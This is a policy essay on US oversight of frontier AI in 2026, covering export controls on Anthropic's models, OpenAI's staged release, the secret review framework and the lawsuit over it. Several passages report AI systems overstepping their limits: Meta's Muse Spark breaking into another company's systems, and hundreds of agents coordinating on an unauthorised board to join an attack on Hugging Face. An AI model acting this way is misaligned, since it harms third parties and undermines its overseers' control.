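Commerce relaxed the ban in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners", according to a copy of the letter cited in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily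 strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, it is harder to see why the ban was necessary.

Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to any future model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. Its staff would work beside the government's testers, and it would supply computing power for government research. It would also report significant bypasses quickly and take part in the order's clearinghouse. According to Asokan (2026), in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, Lutnick's letter of 30 June referred to things Anthropic had "agreed to" do.

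Anthropic was in a poor position to bargain with its best products under a government ban, especially since it had filed for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier. Still, it might have promised much of this anyway. It had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and two days before the ban its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing.

### How export law reaches an AI model

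Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system. Congress and the bureau designed the controls mainly for physical goods and technical know-how, and until June 2026 the controls applied to AI had mostly covered chips.

The rules can also apply inside the United States. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law may treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Suppose a French engineer works for Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa. Giving the engineer a copy of a controlled model's weights could count as exporting them to France. The rule doesn't apply to lawful permanent residents.

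Commerce usually has to write a rule to add an item to its control list, which can take months. A faster option is an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, with no public comment. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and it used one against Anthropic.

Section 3(c) of the order could not stop Commerce from imposing a licence requirement on two models, because it limits only what officials may do under section 3. Commerce relied on the 2018 act, which Trump can't repeal by executive order. He could have told Commerce not to use its export powers on AI models, but section 3(c) doesn't do that. Ten days before Commerce imposed the requirement, the White House could therefore truthfully say that its order created no licensing system.

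It is doubtful whether the 2018 act covers this use. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the government's legal theory plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "novel and uncertain". The difficulty is that an ordinary user never receives the model's weights. When a person in Paris types a question, Anthropic's servers work out the answer and send back only that answer.

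Commerce's rules point against treating that as an export. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a "release" of it, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Under the regulations, showing a foreign national a program's source code, which people write, can also be a deemed export, but providing the compiled version that a computer runs isn't, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

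Commerce could reply that distillation lets a rival copy much of a model's skill from its answers alone. But if a compiled program doesn't become a deemed export because someone might reconstruct its source code, it is unclear why a model should become one because someone might distill it. Another argument is that answers are controlled technology when they contain information needed to build hacking tools. That is more plausible, but only for the few answers that contain such information. Rozenshtein writes that to justify banning all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop those answers.

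The letter did little to settle these doubts. It cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

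The company Legion Legaltech challenged the ban in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have removed the court's reason to rule. A court could not have helped Anthropic much in the short term anyway, because Anthropic had to comply at once and the ban lasted less than three weeks.

Export law is also poorly suited to making a model safe. A licence requirement based on nationality doesn't stop American criminals from using the model. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, it could have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans without fixing the model's weakness. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers to consider whether they need nationality checks. A developer with these checks could keep its American customers through a future ban.

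### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, the most powerful of which is Sol. OpenAI had been showing the models to the government for about a month before the planned launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed them at the White House in early June. The company expected that it might have to release them in stages.

The government went further and asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the request came from the offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, and this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. The Information reported that Altman told staff about the request on 24 June, twelve days after the letter to Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI gave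 about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6.

Descriptions of the government's role vary. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI supplied names and officials gave feedback. These accounts could all describe the same process. It matters more whether OpenAI could have kept a customer that officials disliked, and there is no public example of it trying.

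Like the review described in the order, the limited launch gave early access to the government and then to trusted partners. But under section 3, the developer and the government choose the partners together, and OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each one. There was also no threshold yet for deciding whether GPT-5.6 counted as a covered frontier model. Sol did not reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own safety standard. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an attack but didn't complete one.

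CAISI carried out further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then announced late on 7 July that all three models would be publicly available two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light", citing someone familiar with the matter. The White House denied this. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of releases rested "entirely with the companies".

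No statute or clause of the order required OpenAI to wait, so its cooperation was legally voluntary, and the company described it that way. OpenAI also said publicly that the arrangement kept the best tools from people who needed them and should not become "the long-term default". A company can volunteer for something it dislikes, but the likely consequences of refusing were unusually clear. OpenAI knew that Commerce had just removed a competitor's models from the market after that competitor had reportedly refused a request.

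OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate. It hoped to help shape the framework, and it told users that a short limited release was the best path to a broad one. A public dispute could have delayed the broad release for longer. The limited stage lasted 13 days, while Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks.

### Meta's missing agreement

Meta was in the best position to refuse review. By June, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI all had agreements for CAISI to test their models. Kuo (2026) reports in *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* that Meta was the only major American developer without one, and that its policy staff were in tense talks with the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026) cites a New York Times report, based on four sources, that the administration was pressing Meta to submit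 its models for voluntary review.

Meta replied that it shared the administration's aim of secure American AI. "While we are working through the details, we hope to sign the agreement soon," a spokesperson said in a statement reproduced in TechRadar's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. The statement doesn't identify the details in dispute. Meta attended the White House meeting on the framework on 4 August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies there agreed to the proposed arrangement. It is unclear whether Meta also signed the separate CAISI agreement.

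The pressure on Meta seems to have been political and reputational. Being named in the news as the one holdout is embarrassing, particularly if rivals can advertise their cooperation. But Meta had gone at least seven weeks since CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without signing, and there is no sign that Commerce threatened action against its models. Perhaps officials saw less need, since the alarm that spring was about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

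In early August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. A contractor had mistakenly given the model internet access. An agreement with CAISI might not have prevented the accident, but the accident is a reason to want outside testers to examine Meta's models as well as its competitors'.

### Releases after the framework

The events of June and July don't settle how voluntary the finished framework is. Developers now have an agreed procedure, so officials have less reason to improvise. OpenAI had blamed its limited launch on the lack of such a procedure.

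To judge whether the review of a model released since August was voluntary, it helps to know who ran the tests, how long they lasted, whether they delayed the launch and whether the developer changed anything. Knowing only that the government tested the model isn't enough, because an eager developer and a reluctant one could both truthfully report this in an announcement or system card (the technical report that accompanies a model). The earlier cases provide a comparison. GPT-5.6 had about a month of government previews and 13 days of restricted release. Fable 5 underwent government testing before launch and returned after the ban with a new classifier.

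One leaked term of the framework could also discourage developers from joining. It limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, which officials from several agencies are to run. "Employees" could mean government employees, since a developer would want to keep them from leaking its model, but Nolan takes it to mean the developer's own staff. If Nolan is right, a company that used an unreleased model to write its software might have to stop for a month, and few developers would volunteer for that unless they expected something worse if they refused.

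Developers may also have a commercial reason to take part. According to Nolan, some critics argue that because the framework leaves out open models, buyers may turn to closed models that appear "government-approved". If they are right, a closed-model developer could join to win sales, without pressure from officials. But the review has no passing grade, so customers would be wrong to treat it as a seal of approval.

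### Is it licensing in all but name?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", meaning that companies in practice need permission before they may act. He expects it to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said in Fortune that the country had had an "informal" licensing system since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, calls it a "backdoor" licensing system built from powers that Congress gave for other purposes.

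They argue that the government can get developers to agree without issuing a ban each time. Officials make a request that cites no law. The developer knows that Commerce can send a letter that takes effect the same evening, and that a court challenge would take longer than most product launches can be delayed. So the developer agrees, Commerce never has to send the letter, and the result looks like cooperation to an outsider.

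OpenAI's limited launch is the best evidence for this view. It happened two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI openly disliked the terms, and officials had a say over individual customers. The Anthropic ban shows that the threat was real, but it is weaker evidence that developers need the government's permission to release a frontier model, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 without permission and kept it on sale for three days. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* therefore goes a little too far in drawing that conclusion from the ban.

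An informal system can be worse for a company than a formal one. A licensing law would normally set criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal, none of which Anthropic had on 12 June. Without published criteria, it is also hard to tell whether officials are treating companies equally. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparably capable models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the ban while his department was fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a supply chain risk. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials' concerns went beyond one disfavoured company, though they treated OpenAI more gently.

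The R Street Institute also objects that all software has flaws that need fixing. If one narrow bypass justifies a shutdown, it asks whether the government has a "kill-switch" to use whenever somebody reports one. Anthropic argued that such a standard would stop nearly every new frontier model. The company had cooperated with government testers before launch, but this did not protect it afterwards. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, describes Fable 5 as "reviewed and cleared" by the government, though "cleared" goes further than Anthropic's report that officials had helped test the safeguards. Even so, a developer that sees a tested model withdrawn within days has less reason to think testing is worth its time.

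Law firms tend to be more cautious. Davis Wright Tremaine asked soon after the signing whether officials might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions from developers. Anthropic's promises on the day the controls ended somewhat resemble such concessions, though they followed from export law rather than early access. Ropes & Gray compares the order to California's certification programme for AI suppliers. That programme applies only to companies that sell to the state, but such a standard can shape what other customers expect.

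### Is it too easy to refuse?

Other critics have the opposite complaint, that a safety review shouldn't depend on the company's consent. Amodei is among them, although his company suffered most from government intervention. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that, in a 10 June essay, he called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research. He also wanted the government to be able to block models with unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.

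Meta's case supports this complaint most directly. Meta, a developer with very large resources, could leave its agreement unsigned while its competitors accepted theirs, and the order gave nobody the power to make it sign. Anthropic's reported refusal to pause Fable 5 also supports the complaint. If Sacks's account is right, a voluntary request failed and officials had to use a law written for exports. A statute on dangerous models could have let them order a specific repair without cutting off hundreds of millions of users.

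Making the tests compulsory would not have solved everything. Government testers worked on Fable 5 before its launch, but Amazon's researchers found the bypass that led to the ban. A longer or better test might have caught it, but no developer can promise that its safeguards will withstand every attempt to bypass them. A compulsory system would therefore still need rules on how serious a weakness must be before the government acts. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

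On that scale, Amazon's technique would probably have scored low on the first test if weaker models really could do the same work. The scale comes from companies with products to sell, so officials might weigh the scores differently, but they would at least have had to explain which score justified a ban.

Both complaints can be true, because the review can be too weak to compel an unwilling company while the government as a whole is strong enough to frighten others into taking part. A developer's freedom then depends less on the risk its model poses than on its relations with the White House and how much it could lose from a shutdown.

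### The administration's reply

The White House answers that the order bars mandatory licensing and that all meetings and tests under it are voluntary. On this account, the Anthropic ban was an exception that the company brought on itself. Sacks presented the export controls as a reluctant last resort against a company that put its consumer product ahead of safety. Yet in May he had reportedly warned Trump that a voluntary review could become mandatory, and only weeks later he defended the government's first use of compulsion. He might say that his warning was about a permanent bureaucracy, while the export controls responded to one specific danger.

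Both cases were resolved quickly, which gives the administration's position some support. Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their concerns, and they did so in 18 days. OpenAI's models were on general sale within two weeks of their limited launch. Drug approval, which some officials had used as a comparison in the spring, takes much longer. Neither company had to abandon its model.

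The administration's own language gives less support to its claim that the review is voluntary. When Commerce lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote that it had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A week later the White House said that OpenAI needed no approval. Both statements can be accurate, because export law bound Anthropic and nothing comparable bound OpenAI. In practice, though, GPT-5.6 went on general sale, and Fable 5 came back on sale, only after CAISI had run its tests and officials had no remaining objection.

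## Who can see and check the rules?

As of early December 2026, the government had shown the seven-page framework for the review only to companies it chose. Other developers couldn't know what they would be agreeing to by taking part, and the public couldn't check whether officials were following their own procedure. The order makes the tests secret, but it doesn't require the rules on taking part to be secret.

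### Finished on time, then kept private

On Monday 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been ready by the 1 August deadline. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies.

The next day, the Office of the National Cyber Director met representatives of more than ten companies at the White House, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The guests included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the three companies that had seen the draft. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, says various smaller companies also attended. But a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself, so some of the guests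 may have learned little about it.

Officials told the companies that they would not publish the text, but said they would hold a public event to promote it later in August, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). CBS News reported in September that the framework was still hidden.

People at the meeting weren't sure the text was final. Forlini's sources called it a draft, and some attendees suggested another event to discuss it. The government later gave the framework's date as 31 July, which supports the official's claim that it met the deadline.

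### What outsiders know about the text

As of early December, nobody seems to have published or leaked the full framework, and there is no public sign that officials have revised it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. They described the exclusion of open models, the vague definition of a covered model and the security rules for the 30 days of government access.

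A list that the government produced in a lawsuit gives the framework's title, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", and its length, seven pages. That is short for a document that should set all the conditions on the government's access. Either the terms are brief, or developers agree to the details separately. If the details are separate, publishing the framework would still leave outsiders without some of the most important rules, such as whether the NSA may use a model for its own missions during the review.

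The choice of trusted partners is just as obscure. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain didn't respond. The uncertainty is especially awkward for Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before launch and might reasonably expect early access to later models.

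### Smaller developers and open models

Some companies that officials didn't brief may stay out of the review because they know too little about it, according to Semafor. Suppose Halden, the fictional developer, wasn't briefed. In September it has to decide whether to plan for a month of government access before a December launch, and whether to pay for the secure storage and detailed logs that the framework reportedly requires. A competitor that read the draft in July can plan for both from the start, and may also have persuaded officials to drop a term it disliked.

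The disadvantage is smaller for companies whose models are far from the frontier. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. It is more serious for a company that is catching up, because "state-of-the-art" has no clear definition and the company can't tell when its models have reached that level.

Nolan reports that even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so these developers had little chance to ask.

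Shortly before the deadline, OpenAI and Anthropic had jointly proposed covering all highly capable models, whether open or closed. A source told Axios's newsletter *AI+ Government* (2026) that the companies wanted "an equal playing field" and that the administration was considering the idea. Four days later, officials told the companies at the White House that open models were excluded.

A good safety argument supports the proposal, because a hacker can misuse an open model at least as easily as a closed one. The proposal would also have served the two companies' interests. Both earn most of their money from closed models, so a rule that covered only those would burden them but not competitors who publish their weights.

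On the other side, 高 reports that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had opposed early restrictions on open models through an industry alliance, arguing that open models increase competition and strengthen cyber defence. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since anyone who runs an open model needs chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the week before the briefing, which Nvidia staff attended. There is no public evidence that Huang's visit decided the question, and the administration had its own reasons for promoting American open models.

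### What the order makes secret

Section 3(a) of the order calls for classified tests, and Axios reports that the threshold is classified too. Section 3(b), which covers the framework, does not mention classification. The White House official who announced the framework seemed to accept the distinction, saying that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast [it] to everyone".

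The case for secret tests is fairly strong. If a developer's training data includes the test questions, the model may score well by remembering the answers, which makes the score a poor measure of its skill. A realistic test might also use unpatched software flaws, or methods that the NSA uses against foreign networks. Publishing those would help the attackers whom the review is meant to stop.

Because the review is voluntary, a developer can avoid it by not asking for it. This weakens a common argument for keeping the threshold secret, which is that a developer who knew it could tune a model to score just below it. The argument would matter more if officials started to treat a low score as proof that a model was safe.

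These reasons mostly don't apply to the rules of participation. The government could say which office a developer should contact, how long an answer takes, what agencies may do with a model and how they choose partners without revealing any tests, just as an examination board can publish its syllabus and marking rules while keeping the exam paper sealed. European officials already separate the rules from the tests to some extent. According to Axios, the EU encourages researchers to publish the methods behind their tests and wants several independent checks of a company's results.

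Officials have a better case for withholding a few parts of the framework. Details of where the government stores models could help someone steal them, and a list of partners would show foreign spies which organisations have a powerful model before everyone else. But officials could black out those passages and release the rest.

Critics from several directions wanted the government to disclose more about the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep it secret "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had welcomed parts of the memorandum, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Five Democratic senators had asked the White House for its criteria for assessing models before the briefing, and by September a coalition from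 the left and the right was calling for the framework to be published.

### The lawsuit for the records

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns and litigates on democratic institutions, asked four agencies for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act lets anyone request government documents but exempts some kinds of information. The National Cyber Director's office replied ten days later that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

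Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) requests the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants, and the process for granting access. It also requests records on the legal authority for the framework and for Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. The group said it wasn't seeking the classified tests or thresholds.

The complaint is that secrecy prevents the usual checks on government. Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and a court can't review a decision that nobody can identify. A company that officials exclude from early access can't find out why, and the public can't tell whether officials chose a partner on merit or out of favouritism. The concern about favouritism has some force, since a federal judge found that the government had punished one leading developer that year partly for its public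 criticism.

Protect Democracy also contrasts the government's silence with the response to July's break-in at Hugging Face. On 26 August, about six weeks after the incident, OpenAI published a 37-page report on it. The same day, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own account, based on about 1,300 records of what the AI agents had done. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Other developers can use those findings to improve their own safeguards. But they can't find out whether the government checks for the same behaviour in its review, so they may duplicate its work or miss a problem they assume the review covers.

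Protect Democracy, in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), asked the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and to produce the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. To justify these deadlines, the group argued that new models were passing through the review every few weeks and that California's legislature was voting on AI standards without knowing the federal ones.

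The government responded in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described 132 pages of records that revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of record in a joint report to the court on 15 September.

On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office refused to release anything in those categories, in a letter on behalf of all four agencies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal despite an agreement that the two sides had struck in September. The letter came with an index, a list that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) sets out what the index contains:

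| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, and privileged advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

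The national security ground is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August, because that exemption applies only to properly classified records. Part of the framework may have been classified all along, or officials may have classified it later, but either way they had already shown it to private companies. The 2015 law also seems a poor fit, because it concerns threat information that companies share, and officials wrote the framework themselves.

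The government named the draft order as its record on the legal authority for both the framework and Gold Eagle. The draft dates from three days after Trump cancelled the first signing and includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's legal advisers. If the agencies have no other such record, they may be relying on the president's general powers rather than a statute.

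The 28 messages are the most revealing item, even unread. According to the index, they identify trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model, and the names come from customer lists that developers had submitted. This suggests that developers propose customers and the government approves them, although under the order the two "collaborate" on the choice. The messages start on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, and continue for more than six weeks after the framework was finished. So officials appear to have kept approving customers after the formal review replaced the improvised arrangements of June.

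The index lists no terms of participation for Gold Eagle. The agencies may not have written any, or their search may have missed them.

No court seems to have ruled on the refusal by early December. A judge can read the records privately and order the release of any part that the exemptions don't cover. The agencies say they can't separate out any releasable passage, which is a bold claim given that the press has already reported the document's main terms. Still, judges usually defer to the executive branch on classification, so Protect Democracy may have a better chance of challenging the other grounds for the refusal.

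### Outside assessors and published criteria

On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a remedy that would keep the tests secret. It noted that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and applies it. The federation wants the Department of War to appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These centres do long-term technical work for the government under contracts that restrict their work for anyone else. The federation named four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already receives flaw reports for Gold Eagle.

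In Halden's case, a team from one of these centres would check the NSA's assessment of the model, and federal agencies with security clearances would still make the final decision. FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services, works similarly. The centre's team would have no financial reason to please Halden, because developers don't fund it.

The centres would be less independent of the government, because the Department of War pays for much of their work. The proposal counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. An assessor might catch a technical mistake, such as a faulty test that overstates a model's skill, but it might hesitate to accuse a major client of setting the threshold too low. The extra step would also take time, which the proposal considers manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff. Halden could avoid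 delaying its launch if the assessors did their work before the 30 days began.

The other half of the plan would have NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, after consulting the directors of the NSA and CISA. One criterion might be that an applicant maintains software that many hospitals depend on. A small company that met it could apply with some confidence, and a rejected company could argue that officials had misapplied the rule. Currently, a company may not know that a list exists.

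Trump could order the plan himself, without an act of Congress, but the administration doesn't seem to have adopted either half. Even under the plan, the government could keep the terms on the use of models secret, so Protect Democracy still wouldn't learn everything it wants to know.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further and put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, told Nolan that this oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

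This would reverse the order's main choice about who is in charge. A civilian agency could decide whether Halden's model is covered, with the NSA as its technical adviser. A statute would override the order and could also fund the work.

Civilian leadership wouldn't automatically make the review public. A civilian agency would still need classified tests and staff with clearances, and it can also refuse requests for records. Two of the four agencies that withheld the framework, Commerce's export bureau and the Treasury, are civilian. The practical benefit would come from specific legal duties, such as publishing criteria, reporting to Congress or explaining a decision to the company. The main drawback would be less cyber expertise, because even CAISI doesn't have the NSA's experience of real attacks.

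As of early December, the House doesn't seem to have voted on the bill. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and supporters would have to introduce it again to revive it. Trahan's party won November's midterm elections, which may help the bill pass, though Trump could veto it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. To block a model under the draft, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

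The draft bill would give officials a power they lack under the order, whose section 3 lets Halden launch regardless of what the testers find. That power would be harder to use than June's export controls. According to Protect Democracy, Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under the bill, officials would first have had to persuade a judge, with evidence that a technique from Amazon's researchers threatened an imminent catastrophe. They would probably have failed if, as Anthropic found, weaker models could write the same attack code.

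That is reassuring for developers, but "imminent" is a high standard. Suppose testers find that Halden's model can break into the control systems of water utilities. They don't know of anyone who plans to use it that way, and after the launch it may be too late to stop anyone who tries. A judge could reasonably find the danger catastrophic but not imminent. A lower standard, such as a substantial likelihood of severe harm, would cover this case and still require officials to show their evidence.

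The bill would protect developers only if it also closed the other routes. If Commerce could still send a letter under export law, officials in a hurry would have little reason to go to court.

Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, partly because its outside evaluators would need no licence, so a developer might be able to choose a friendly or inexperienced one. This seems inconsistent with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call in June for testing by a *qualified* third party. The draft would also override some state laws, which Anthropic was reported in August to oppose unless Congress passed something at least as strong. The company told critics that the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. No member of Congress appears to have introduced the draft by early December.

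Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, proposed an independent body, with industry support and federal supervision, to verify voluntary safety audits. The plan would give auditors a common supervisor but wouldn't let anyone block a model.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In August, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick jointly led the administration's dealings with developers over AI oversight, according to 高. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge.

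The task force followed an agreement that Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The agreement is formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump said he would choose about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

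Clayton's appointment gives developers one senior official to call, but it doesn't appear to change who runs the review. The order gives the Director of National Intelligence no role, and Trump doesn't seem to have amended it. Clayton oversees the NSA, so he could ask its director to explain a decision, but he is hardly an outside check on an intelligence agency.

His vice chairs make the task force broader than the review. They include Scott Kupor, whom Trump chose to run the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, whom he made chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Another is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo supported designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic therefore has to discuss its safety controls with an official it has been fighting in court.

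On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold its board committee's first review by then, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

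The new controls are meant to fill a gap in the order. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies are to check that their models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An OpenAI model accessed systems unexpectedly at Hugging Face, and the order's benchmark measures only hacking skill. The checks also concern the company's controls and need not wait for a launch, so they could cover models that are never released.

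The auditors are a less promising way for outsiders to check the rules. Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it, and Stan notes that auditors have no deadline for finishing. The announced commitments don't require a company to publish the findings or give them to Clayton. If he asked for a report and a company refused, he could rely only on an agreement that Trump called "morally binding". Microsoft attended the August briefing on the framework but isn't among the six companies that signed it.
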